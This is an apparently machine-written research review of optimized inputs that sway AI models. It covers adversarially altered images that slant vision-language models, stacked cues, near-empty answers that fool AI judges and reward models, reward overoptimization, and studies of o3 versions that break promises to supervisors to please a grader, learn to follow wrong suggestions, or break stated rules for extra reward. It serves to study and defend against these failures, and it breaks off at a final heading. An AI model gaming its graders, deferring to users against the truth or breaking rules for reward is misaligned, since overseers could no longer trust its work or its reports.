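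"Preference" here means the slant of what the model writes, not whether it would choose the altered picture over another one, as it would with a euphoric. In several tests, the alteration instead made the model disparage the city, pizza or person in the picture. A seller could use such an image against a rival's hotel, or reverse the slant to promote their own.

The table shows how often a model picked the answer with the attacker's slant when the researchers gave it two answers to choose from. For the last column, they left the picture unaltered and gave the model a written instruction to adopt the slant.

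| Slant and model | Original image | Altered image | Original image with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparages a city, LLaVA 1.5 | 18.5 per cent | 74.1 per cent | 31.5 per cent |
| Disparages a city, Llama 3.2 | 1.9 per cent | 100 per cent | 50.0 per cent |
| Disparages a person, Llama 3.2 | 10.0 per cent | 50.0 per cent | 83.3 per cent |
| Favours war over peace, Llama 3.2 | 14.6 per cent | 78.2 per cent | 72.7 per cent |
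| Favours wealth, LLaVA 1.5 | 46.0 per cent | 89.0 per cent | 73.5 per cent |

Altered images usually override the instruction. The test questions were new to the models, but each of the tests about a city, a person or war used a single picture and 30 to 55 questions. The researchers also made patches and borders that worked on pictures the search had not used. A border around landscape photographs raised the share of disparaging choices from 28.3 to 53.3 per cent on LLaVA and from 23 to 100 per cent on Llama. But a border is easier for a person to notice.

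This attack had to change pixel values by more than the smallest possible step, although in theory the effects of one-step changes across all the pixels could add up to swing a choice. For the city picture on LLaVA, changing pixel values by one step had no effect, eight steps had a modest effect and 16 had a strong one. Sixteen steps is only about 6 per cent of a pixel's range, but it gives a defender more opportunity to interfere.

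### Which inputs qualify as superstimuli

An input must draw a stronger response than any natural alternative to pass the choice test. Evil twins cannot pass, because they are optimized to produce the same response as an ordinary prompt. Adversarial suffixes draw compliance that a plain request does not, but readable attacks drew more, so the suffixes are not especially potent. Altered images were more effective than a written instruction in most of these comparisons, though a better-written instruction might have had more effect.

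Stacked cues control a model's answer much more effectively than random fillings of the same template, but nobody compared them with simply telling the model which number to pick. They qualify as superstimuli only if the comparison excludes text that argues for or requests a particular answer. That restriction is reasonable for an attacker who wants to avoid notice.

Stacked cues also have the strongest evidence of working through the system that handles ordinary inputs. The same estimated effects describe both the small differences between random prompts and the large differences at the extremes, so the extreme prompts seem to exaggerate something that happens in every prompt. Ball and Hasrati's finding suggests that suffixes also act partly on a model's normal mechanism for refusing. But when a string stops working after light fine-tuning, its effect looks more like a malfunction than a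 response to an exaggerated cue.

None of these studies shows whether an effect persists, since the experiments on cues used one question at a time and Lan and colleagues tested only single exchanges. Suffixes defeat the purpose of a refusal, and a slanted description defeats the purpose of asking for a fair one. Swaying a choice between 5 and 7 defeats no purpose, but an assistant whose moral advice depends on typos serves its user badly.

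Of these inputs, stacked cues are therefore the most like the gull chick's red rod, but they exaggerate an influence on an answer rather than an attraction to an object.

### Filters and rephrasing

Gibberish strings are fairly easy to filter, because a language model can calculate how improbable a text is and gibberish is extremely improbable. Lan and colleagues note that such filters often catch optimized suffixes. Rephrasing a prompt before the model reads it should also disrupt strings that depend on exact tokens, as evil twins partly do. Neither measure helps much against the readable attacks that Hofer and colleagues found more effective, because these look like normal text and keep their meaning when reworded.

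A filter can instead look for harmful intent. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a detector that reads a model's internal state at the last token of a prompt. On Llama 8B it had an F1 score of 86.3, where 100 means it caught every harmful prompt and raised no false alarms. Adding 50 harmless tokens to jailbreak prompts lowered the score by 1.3 points, and adding 200 lowered it by 4.8. Those tokens were only padding, and a suffix optimized to fool the detector might lower the score much more. This kind of filter also can't catch stacked cues, since a story about a walk contains no harmful intent.

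Simple processing makes altered images much less effective. The altered picture of the city made LLaVA choose the disparaging answer 74.1 per cent of the time. Mild compression cut that to 48.2 per cent, and halving the picture's size cut it to 31.5 per cent. Strong random noise cut it to 20.4 per cent, which is one more question out of 54 than with the original picture, but it also removes detail that the user may need. Lan and colleagues warn that an attacker could include the same processing in the search and find an image that still works after it.

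Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest defending against stacked cues by converting inputs to a standard form, rephrasing them at random, averaging a model's answers over several versions, or training models to ignore irrelevant details, but they did not test any of these. In a related experiment, they had Claude Fable 5 write 15 new versions of the text surrounding a list of animals. Each version shifted the model's overall leaning towards 5 or 7, but the animals' relative effects stayed almost exactly the same. This shows that an attacker does not need to know the surrounding prompt. It is weak evidence about rephrasing as a defence, because the researchers left the list of animals unchanged.

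Rephrasing should work better when the cue is the wording itself. A spell checker would remove the typos, and a program that randomly reworded each sentence would undo the attacker's selection, so the model would read a typical version of the story. Its answer would still vary between versions, but averaging the answers to nine independent versions would cut that variation to a third.

Rephrasing cannot remove a cue that lies in the content, because a faithful rewording of a list of wasps and vipers still mentions wasps and vipers. It is safer to keep irrelevant text away from the model when it makes the decision. A hotel-booking agent could first extract the price, location and cancellation terms, then choose from those alone. The seller would no longer control the wording or the incidental details, as long as the extraction step cannot itself be manipulated.

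## Inputs that fool reward models and AI judges

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score, which developers use to train other models. An AI judge is an ordinary language model instructed to grade answers. An overrated input is easier to define for these models than for a chatbot, because their scores have a stated purpose. If a worthless answer gets a high score, the model has made a mistake, whether or not it likes anything.

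### How a reward model learns to score

To train a reward model, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The model learns to give each response a score *r* so that differences between scores predict people's choices. According to Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, these scores typically follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a close relative of the Thurstonian model:

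*P*(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

The gap between the two scores is therefore the log-odds that a person prefers A. For each pair, training reduces the loss

loss = −ln *P*(people prefer the chosen response to the rejected one)

If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the formula gives a probability of 88 per cent and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts the weights to narrow or reverse the gap.

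A reward model's training loss covers only responses that people compared. Annotators rarely see blank answers or strings of random tokens, so the scores for such inputs are largely arbitrary.

### Scoring every possible word

Christian and colleagues used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. Because they tested every token, they were certain to find each model's highest-scoring single-token answer, which an ordinary search might miss.

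Two reward models from the same developer scored text very differently. The one built on Gemma 2 gave some of its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder", and its lowest to slurs and words for violent crimes. The one built on Llama 3.2 gave its highest score to "freedom" and most of its lowest to fragments of code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, probably because such words often appear in responses that annotators reject.

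There are too many multi-token strings to test them all, so the researchers adapted an existing search method for finding jailbreak suffixes. On the Gemma model, "LOVE" alone scored 4.6, while the same word between formatting marks scored 9.0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means people would choose the formatted version about 99 times in 100, which is hard to believe. One of the best answers the search found to "What is the worst thing ever?" ends with a claim that it has won. The reward model may have scored it higher because of that claim.

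Christian and colleagues call these strings "superstimuli". The name is slightly exaggerated, because single words are a weak comparison and the best ordinary answers might score just as high.

The researchers also compared the models' rankings with those of 12,515 users of a website where people choose between pairs of things, such as bike lanes and sliced bread. On average, a reward model put about 65 per cent of pairs in the same order as the users did, and two reward models agreed on about 78 per cent. The users ranked the universe first out of more than 7,000 items, but its average rank among the models was 320. Some disagreement is expected, because the users weren't a representative sample and could see pictures. But the models' rankings clearly differ from people's even on ordinary words that weren't chosen to get extreme scores.

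### Near-empty answers that pass

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a flaw they found by accident while training a model to answer questions. Qwen2.5-72B judged each answer by comparing it with a reference solution. Partway through training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model being trained had learned to write only a stock opening phrase that announces a solution, and the judge kept marking this correct.

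The researchers then gave ten near-empty answers, including a blank, punctuation marks and stock openings, to a range of judges. They used five sets of questions, from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics and general knowledge. None of the answers contained a solution, so a sound judge would have rejected them all.

| Judge | Passed, average | Passed, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 per cent | 95.1 per cent |
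| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 per cent | 90.9 per cent |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 per cent | 53.6 per cent |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 per cent | 31.0 per cent |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 per cent | 57.7 per cent |
| General-Verifier (specialist judge) | 9.7 per cent | 87.0 per cent |
| o1 | 6.0 per cent | 37.3 per cent |

The failure rates behind the averages were uneven. Claude 4 Sonnet almost never passed a blank answer on one set of mixed-subject questions, but it passed 57.7 per cent of them on a set of school mathematics problems. A developer who had tested it only on the mixed subjects would have thought it safe.

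These judges are old, and current ones may do much better. But the results show that a judge can agree closely with people on normal answers and still fail on abnormal ones. Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts on normal answers scored 0.88 for agreement with human verdicts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Larger judges were not safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had fairly few false passes and good agreement on normal answers, but the rate of false passes rose again at 32 and 72 billion. One possible reason is that a large model answers the question itself, finds that its own answer matches the reference, and gives the response the credit. This would explain why hiding the question cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-pass rate on school arithmetic from 87.6 per cent to zero. On general reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent, and judges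 often need to see those questions to grade the answers at all.

### The judge scores and another model searches

A gull chick turns towards the red rod and pecks at it, but a judge only scores the inputs it receives and doesn't seek out more. In that respect, a fooled judge is more like a faulty scale than an animal with a craving. The comparison is closer in other respects. Passing blank answers completely defeats the judge's purpose, and if its weights are fixed, its response doesn't weaken with repetition as the chicks' did.

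A model trained on a judge's scores can find the judge's weakness without an attacker, as happened in Zhao and colleagues' failed run.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens as such a search continues. Tracking real human preferences would have taken a huge number of labels, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label pairs of responses and trained a second reward model, the proxy, on those labels. They then optimized responses against the proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by keeping the best of many samples, and scored the results with the gold model. As they continued to optimize the proxy's score, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

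For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original, and *α* and *β* depend on the proxy's size and training data. The curve peaks at *d* = exp(*α*/*β* − 1) and returns to zero at *d* = exp(*α*/*β*), which is about 2.7 times as far from the start. If *α* is 3 and *β* is 1, the gold score peaks at 7.4 when *d* is 7.4, and all of the gain has gone by the time *d* reaches 20. A developer would like to stop at the peak, but the proxy's score gives no sign of where it is. Finding it takes a separate and better measure of quality.

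The problem also occurs in methods that train a model directly on people's comparisons, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not help and may have made the decline worse. It is less clear how much extra comparison data would help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study varied the amount of data but found no explicit law for its effect.

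### From a flawed score to a learned goal

A scorer's preferences can shape what it scores, as mate choice in widowbirds illustrates. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes an experiment in which the biologist Malte Andersson cut feathers from some males' tails and glued them to others'. The males with lengthened tails mated more successfully. If females keep choosing longer tails, tails should get longer over the generations. Reinforcement learning can likewise spread a trait the scorer prefers through a model's answers within a single training run.

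Soubki and colleagues show that the spread follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that anyone can see in the text of an answer, it reduces to

change in the trait's average level = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

where *s* is how strongly an answer shows the trait and *ω* is the factor by which one training step multiplies that answer's probability. Suppose that a fifth of a model's answers flatter the user. If a training step multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.2 and of every other answer by 0.95, the covariance is 0.04 and the share of flattery rises from 20 to 24 per cent. If the odds of flattery keep growing by the same factor, the share passes 70 per cent after ten steps. The equation doesn't require anyone to have rewarded flattery, only that flattering answers earned more on average.

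To test this, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer from "another person", and the model earned a reward only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model came to follow almost every suggestion, including wrong ones. Although the reward was accurate, the model learned to defer to the user because deferring was an easy way to be right.

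The equation also implies that training can amplify an overrated trait only if the model sometimes produces answers with that trait. Training would therefore almost certainly never discover a string as improbable as the one that Kwa and colleagues found for a reward model. Stock opening phrases are a much greater danger because models write them often. An attacker who wanted a stranger exploit to spread would first have to get examples of it into the text that the model learns to imitate.

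Reward-seeking is a greater worry than a habit of writing empty openings, which isn't yet a goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

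| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40 per cent | 24 per cent | 0.7 |
| Later in training | 87 per cent | 9 per cent | 4.2 |

The later version followed the grader's supposed preference much more closely. It broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before reading any documents, and far less often after reading the ones about an honest grader. But it was honest because it believed honesty would be rewarded, so a different belief could make it dishonest again.

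Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in 14 coding tests where the grader and another authority disagreed about harmless matters, such as single or double quotation marks. As training progressed, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers. The model's choices changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, on reward hacking raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

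Variety in training may explain why reward-seeking spreads. A trick that works in one training environment is rewarded only there, while working out what the grader will reward can earn reward in any environment. If 10,000 training steps cover 100 environments equally, each local trick is reinforced for at most 100 steps, while reward-seeking could be reinforced for all 10,000. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical framework for these pressures and predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. In the simpler model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough.

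Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says such motives are far from certain to arise, especially if developers use inoculation prompting, which means telling a model during training that an exploit is allowed so that using it isn't disobedience. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model would receive. But that training may not rule out these motives, because a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what its graders approve of looks the same as a well-behaved model.

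If a model seeks reward, an attacker could influence it by making claims about what the grader rewards, instead of finding an input that the model overrates. In one transcript, a user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number, but text beside the request indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model disregarded the user's request. Højmark and colleagues picked this example for its clarity, and they also report a case in which the newer GPT-5.5 treated such a conflict as a test and followed the user's request. Planting documents in training data might work better, since fine-tuning on such documents did change the models' behaviour. However, the researchers trained on about 20 million tokens of these documents and nothing else, and an attacker's pages would be a tiny part of a normal training set.

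### Protecting the scorer

The simplest defence is to train the judge on bad answers like those that fooled it. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled these openings as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary graded answers and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. The resulting judge accepted 0.1 per cent of the near-empty answers on average and 2.9 per cent in the worst case.

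Most of the improvement came from the ordinary data. The same model trained on the 160,000 graded answers alone passed the test answers 1.1 per cent of the time on average, down from 12.6 per cent before that training. The extra examples mattered more for the worst case, which they cut from 11.5 to 2.9 per cent. With them, accuracy fell from 95.0 to 94.5 per cent on one public test of judges and rose from 82.5 to 84.4 per cent on a harder one. The judge had learned more than a list of phrases to reject, because none of the ten test answers appeared among the new training examples, and the blanks and punctuation marks in the test look nothing like the first sentences of solutions used in training. But a test with ten fixed answers is weak evidence of how the judge would handle a new search for answers that fool it.

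Having the judge reason before its verdict and then taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably reduce false passes. Qwen2.5-72B's false-pass rate fell from 51.4 to 5.3 per cent on mixed subjects but rose from 87.6 to 95.5 per cent on school arithmetic. Qwen2.5-7B's rate on arithmetic rose from 12.8 to 87.6 per cent.

Ensembles, which combine several scorers, should help when each scorer has different faults. The two reward models that preferred "LOVE" and "freedom", for example, might cancel out some of each other's faults. Ensembles help less when the scorers share a fault. On school arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B passed one stock opening 90.9 per cent of the time, Llama 3 70B 86.5 per cent and Llama 3 8B 88.3 per cent. If a pass required all three to agree, the phrase would still pass at least 65 per cent of the time, even if their mistakes overlapped as little as possible. Christian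 and colleagues found that reward models inherit biases from the language models they are built on, so an ensemble probably needs members built on different ones. Each member also adds computation, because it has to score every answer.

A reward that levels off can still fail if agents have an easy way to reach the maximum. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes small game-playing agents that received a bounded reward for keeping simulated needs satisfied. When an easy action reset those needs, the agents learned to repeat it and stopped solving their task, although solving it would have earned more. The study then used an automated search to choose a better reward. With that reward, agents that had a penalty-free reset action, which was absent during the search, did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone.

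Developers can avoid AI judges where a program can check the answer. A program that compares mathematical answers by fixed rules does not favour confident openings, but it rejects or misreads many good answers. The one that Zhao and colleagues tested was right 67 per cent of the time on a benchmark where the best AI judge reached 96 per cent.

Accurately checking a model's work doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on office-style tasks with stated rules, such as a limit on calls to a paid service. In a quarter of the training tasks, breaking a rule earned more reward than any permitted approach. After 128 training updates, the model broke the rules for extra reward in 97.9 per cent of attempts at one task. The reward for that task correctly measured real work, and the extra calls did produce more work.

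Shen then subtracted a fixed penalty whenever a program detected a broken rule. In theory this works if the penalty exceeds the gap between the best rule-breaking reward and the best permitted one. If those are 0.9 and 0.6, the penalty must be above 0.3. In a test on 32 new tasks of a different kind, the model with the penalty completed 89.1 per cent of them without breaking a rule, compared with 53.1 per cent for the model without it, and both versions finished all the work. The method requires someone to write a check for each rule before training starts. Adding the penalty after a model had learned to break the rules only partly reversed this behaviour.

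## Evidence from inside the model

Behaviour alone may not show whether a euphoric image works through a model's preferences or acts as a hidden command. Researchers who have the weights can look for the difference in the model's activations, the vectors it computes for each token at each layer. An optimized input works through the model's preferences if it changes the activations that determine ordinary choices, but if it changes the answer in some other way, it looks more like a malfunction.

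### Probes, steering and removal

A linear probe is a formula that predicts some quantity from activations. For the fitted utility of an option, it takes the form

predicted utility = *w* · *x* + *b*

where *x* is the activation vector at one token and layer, *w* is a vector of weights and *b* is a constant. The dot product *w* · *x* multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Researchers fit *w* and *b* on some options and test them on others. The weights also define a direction, because moving *x* along *w* raises the predicted utility.

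An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Bianco and Shiller (2026) therefore distinguish where information about pleasure and pain is available in the small model Gemma 2 9B from where the model uses it. Testing where the model uses it requires an intervention.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, which tests whether the direction is enough to change behaviour. Removal subtracts the part of the activations that lies along the direction, which tests whether the behaviour depends on it. For example, if the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the activations are (3, 1), the component along the direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Steering by 2 units raises it to 4.6. Removal changes the activations to (1.44, −1.08), which reduces the component to zero and leaves the part at right angles to the direction unchanged.

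### Predicting choices from activations

Ren and colleagues trained probes on twelve open models, using the activations at the last token of each conversation. According to Williams, the probes predicted 82.9 per cent of pairwise choices, compared with 84.6 per cent for utilities fitted directly to the choices. The activations therefore contained information about the models' preferences before anyone asked the models to compare two conversations.

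But a probe might do well just by recognizing a conversation's topic, since models fairly reliably rate creative work above jailbreak attempts. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to complete, fitted utilities to 6,000 tasks, and used part of the set to train probes that predict utilities from the models' activations. For comparison, they trained another probe on the output of a separate model that only encodes what a text is about. The probes on the models' own activations predicted utilities better, especially for topics left out of the training data.

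A stricter test keeps the task the same and changes how the model values it. When Gemma played its default character, its probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones on the same topics. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe scored harmful tasks 1.15 points above harmless ones. The text-encoder probe still scored harmful tasks lower. In the larger Qwen model, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

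Small changes of context also shifted the probe's scores. Gilg and colleagues gave the models a ten-sentence biography and changed one sentence so that the character either loved or hated a particular subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the score of the task matching that subject shifted more than that of any of the other 49 tasks. The probe therefore tracks something closer to the model's current valuation of a task than to the task's topic. It also separated true statements from false ones, although it was trained only on choices between tasks, so the probe's direction may represent a broader kind of approval than preference.

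### A direction that controls choices in one model

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the direction affects Gemma's choices by adding it to the tokens describing one task and subtracting it from those describing the other. The change was at most 6 per cent of the activations' average size. Across 150 pairs of tasks, Gemma chose the task with the direction added about 99 per cent of the time. When the researchers reversed the steering, it chose that task about 1 per cent of the time. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose the 6 per cent limit after seeing the results, but the effect is too large for that to matter much.

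| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities of new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Correlation for topics left out of training | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Change in choices between negative and positive steering | 94 points | 6 points |
| Choices unchanged after removing the direction | 98 to 99 per cent | – |

The utilities of the larger model, Qwen 3.5 122B, were easier to read, but steering barely changed its choices, even at 40 times the strength. The steering test was a pilot with ten pairs. The model also sends each token through only some of its parts, and steering one layer may work poorly in models built that way. Still, a direction that controls one model's choices doesn't show how models in general choose.

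The removal result is harder to explain. Although the direction can be used to change Gemma's choices, removing it left almost all of them as they were, while removing a random direction changed between 4 and 25 per cent of them. Gilg and colleagues think the information behind a choice is spread over many directions, so the model can choose without this one. Consistent with this, new probes trained after the removal still predicted utilities for familiar topics, though they did badly on unfamiliar ones.

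When the researchers steered only one of two harmless tasks, lowering its value could control the choice completely, while raising it helped only a little. They suggest this is because Gemma already values most harmless tasks highly. If product listings behave the same way, a seller would gain more from making a rival's listing less attractive than from making their own more attractive.

Steering along the same direction throughout a conversation raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 per cent. In Ren and colleagues' tests, euphoric images usually raised compliance by less than 5 percentage points. The two studies tested different models, but another of Gilg and colleagues' experiments suggests a reason for the gap. They gave Gemma long business documents, some of which contained an ethical problem, and steered single passages. When they applied negative steering to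 a harmless passage placed where the problem would have been, Gemma raised imaginary ethical concerns 49 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent when they steered a neutral passage elsewhere. The valuation stayed attached to the steered text. A model might likewise find a euphoric image attractive without finding the request beside it any more acceptable.

### Where the choice is stored

Gemma seems to evaluate the options first and then store its choice in later layers. Steering the task descriptions worked best in layers 17 to 26. To find where the choice is stored, Gilg and colleagues ran each pair of tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the marker that closes the user's turn from one run into the other. Doing this at a single layer between 28 and 34 reversed the choice more than half the time.

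In one set of cases, pasting the activations normally reversed 84 per cent of choices. It still reversed 31 per cent when the second prompt contained two entirely different tasks, so the activations must partly encode "take whatever is in the second position". The rest of the effect depended on the preferred task being one of the options.

An optimized input could therefore bypass a model's preferences by producing the stored choice directly, without changing how the model values the options. Swapping the order of the options would expose an input that only favoured a position, but not one that marked a particular option as already chosen.

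### Emotions and a sense of success

Other researchers have looked for directions that correspond to emotions. Williams describes a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, who had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read short stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions. They computed a vector for each emotion by averaging the activations and subtracting the average for the other emotions. The main axis along which these vectors differed correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are.

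Steering with single emotions changed behaviour that matters for safety. Adding the "desperate" vector made the model more likely to blackmail someone who stood in its way and to game its reward, while "loving" made it more sycophantic. But "happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, so how pleasant an emotion was didn't reliably predict its effect on safety. An attacker seeking these effects would need to induce a particular emotion, and an input optimized only to be preferred might induce the wrong one.

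To try to separate reward from emotion, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, trained a small model to walk through a text maze whose squares each held one of three emoji. The emoji were chosen to have no pleasant or unpleasant associations. One earned a reward, another a penalty, and the third a small penalty per step. They compared the model's activations for moves onto each emoji. The vectors for reward and penalty pointed in nearly opposite directions, and the same axis separated right from wrong answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions.

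Steering towards reward made the model more positive and more confident in its answers. Steering towards the penalty made it refuse more often and repeatedly interrupt its reasoning to look for mistakes. All of these effects also appeared in a copy of the model that had not been trained on the maze, so training seems to have attached the emoji to an existing axis. Han and colleagues interpret this axis as an estimate of how well things are going for the model's goals.

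According to *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs*, the refusals were of harmless requests, so the greater compliance is not evidence of a jailbreak. The effect on self-checking may be the bigger risk for an agent, because an input that produced a false sense of success could stop it from looking for errors it would normally catch. Han told a reader that he did not think the trained model "liked" the rewarded emoji outside the maze, although the team had not studied this rigorously. This suggests a model can have a signal that a task is going well without being generally attracted to whatever produced it.

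### Choices that depend on a hidden state

Steering can change a model's choice through the words the model writes while it is being steered. If a model is made to describe a place gloomily and is then asked whether it wants to go back, its answer may just be a response to its own description. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found a way to remove the words from the comparison. Valence means how positive or negative a state is.

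The researchers first had a model write six short passages about each of two made-up places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", without any steering. They then fed the same text back through the model, steering it towards a positive or negative state only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they switched the steering off and asked which zone the model would continue in. The words were identical every time, so the runs differed only in the cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for text it has already read.

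In five of seven open models, more positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone. The effect reversed when the model was asked which zone to avoid, so the steering had not simply made one name more likely to appear in the answer. The two exceptions were Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B. Gilg and colleagues controlled Gemma's choices almost completely, so its different result here suggests that it represents general positive or negative tone differently from a preference between tasks.

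Berg and Kaiser also rewrote the passages so that a person called Maya visited the zones. In the three models they tested, steering during her visits shifted the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits. It also changed the model's prediction of what a third person, who had visited neither zone, would choose. The steered state seems to become a property of the place that anyone might care about. For a hotel-booking agent, the equivalent would be a picture that made the hotel seem better even after the agent had moved on to other listings. But an outsider cannot steer activations directly, and Berg and Kaiser did not test whether an optimized picture could have such a lasting effect.

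In an early version of one model, OLMo 2 32B, the link between the hidden state and the choice was weak. It strengthened mostly during direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of responses with one marked as better. The positive–negative direction hardly changed during this stage. Training on preferences therefore appears to connect an existing direction to choice, much as reward became attached to an existing axis in Han and colleagues' maze.

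In a final experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave the same model one tool that applied an unexplained "adjustment" to its internal state and another that cleared it. The model cleared full-strength negative steering on about 35 per cent of turns, positive steering on 4 to 5 per cent and random steering on about 7 per cent. It tried to bring back positive steering in 13.5 per cent of conversations, compared with 10 per cent when there had been no steering to bring back, a difference that could easily be chance. The model avoided negative steering more than it sought positive steering, which fits poorly with the idea of an irresistible lure. An attacker might find it easier to drive such a model away from something than to attract it.

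### What optimized prompts leave behind

Optimized text produces recognizable activations in a model. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) made optimized, unreadable counterparts of ordinary prompts for 17 open models and a small one they trained on children's stories. They trained simple classifiers on the activations at each prompt's last token. The classifiers separated optimized prompts from ordinary ones with high accuracy, even when they used only a few of the activation values. The classifiers did little better than chance at telling one set of ordinary prompts from another.

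Optimized prompts can have a distinct signature inside the model without taking a separate route to the answer. Melamed and colleagues set the most telling activation values to zero and checked how far the model's ten likeliest next tokens changed. In most layers, the predictions changed about as much for ordinary prompts as for optimized ones. Both kinds of prompt also depended heavily on the same sort of token, often the final punctuation mark. However, an earlier study of two other models, which Melamed and colleagues cite, found that optimized prompts activated distinct pathways, so the result may vary between models.

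Defenders could use the signature to catch strings whose effect is otherwise invisible, but if optimized prompts are rare, most alarms would be false. Suppose a classifier catches 99 per cent of optimized prompts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary ones. If one prompt in 10,000 is optimized, only about one alarm in 100 will be real. Such a classifier would work better for triggering a second check than for blocking users.

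The twins were also full of rare tokens, so readable euphorics and stacked cues may leave no such signature. A defender could instead monitor a preference direction and flag any input that scores far above all natural options. This would also catch a readable euphoric if it works through that direction. But Gilg and colleagues found that a probe trained on the default assistant could barely predict the preferences of a version of Qwen they had fine-tuned to be sadistic, so a defender would need to retest the monitor after every round of training.

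### Pleasure, preference or performance

Several of these studies describe their findings in terms of functional pleasure, emotion or welfare, meaning states that function like feelings whether or not the model feels anything. Williams argues that the evidence does not show that models have even these functional states. He accepts that the studies found internal states that vary from positive to negative, come in degrees and respond systematically to what the model reads. But he says three other explanations would fit these findings equally well. The states could be preferences, which encode what a model will pursue without being pleasant. They could be judgements of value, like a chess player's unemotional assessment that the game is going well. Or they could belong to a character that the model is playing.

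The role-play explanation has the most direct support. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same emotion vectors were active when Claude spoke as itself, when it played a sad character on request, and when it represented the user's feelings. The Maya result also supports this explanation, because a state that belonged to the model should matter more on the model's own visits than on Maya's.

Williams also says that Ren and colleagues did not explore any "more-of-this" action to match the button that ended conversations. That is true of the button experiment, but in the study's repeated-choice test, models kept returning to euphoric images, which is a clear case of approach behavior. Williams acknowledges this test in an appendix footnote, but replies that the models were choosing pictures, not changes to their own internal states, and that the images are "more like superstimuli" than drugs.

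The distinction is fair if the question is whether models have something like pleasure. A person who takes a painkiller treats the pain and not the injury, and Williams wants evidence that models do something comparable. Berg and Kaiser come close to providing it, since the model used their tools to remove negative steering without being told what it was. But the model could read the text it had produced under steering, so it may have been reacting to its own gloomy sentences. It also mostly didn't seek a positive state when it had the chance.

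A gull chick that pecks at a red rod is pursuing the rod, whether or not it is also trying to change its own state. Similarly, an attacker using a superstimulus needs only a valuation that drives the model's choices. Williams's reply concedes that Gilg and colleagues' steering result is the strongest evidence so far for such a valuation, a common scale on which a model compares different options before choosing.

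If the valuation belongs to a character the model is playing, an input optimized against the default assistant might lose its appeal once a company gives its agent another role. Gilg and colleagues' results suggest that this protection would be partial. The direction they found with the default assistant also controlled choices when the model played six other characters, moving those choices from about 5 to 95 per cent on average, even though the characters had different preferences.

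### Following a euphoric through the model

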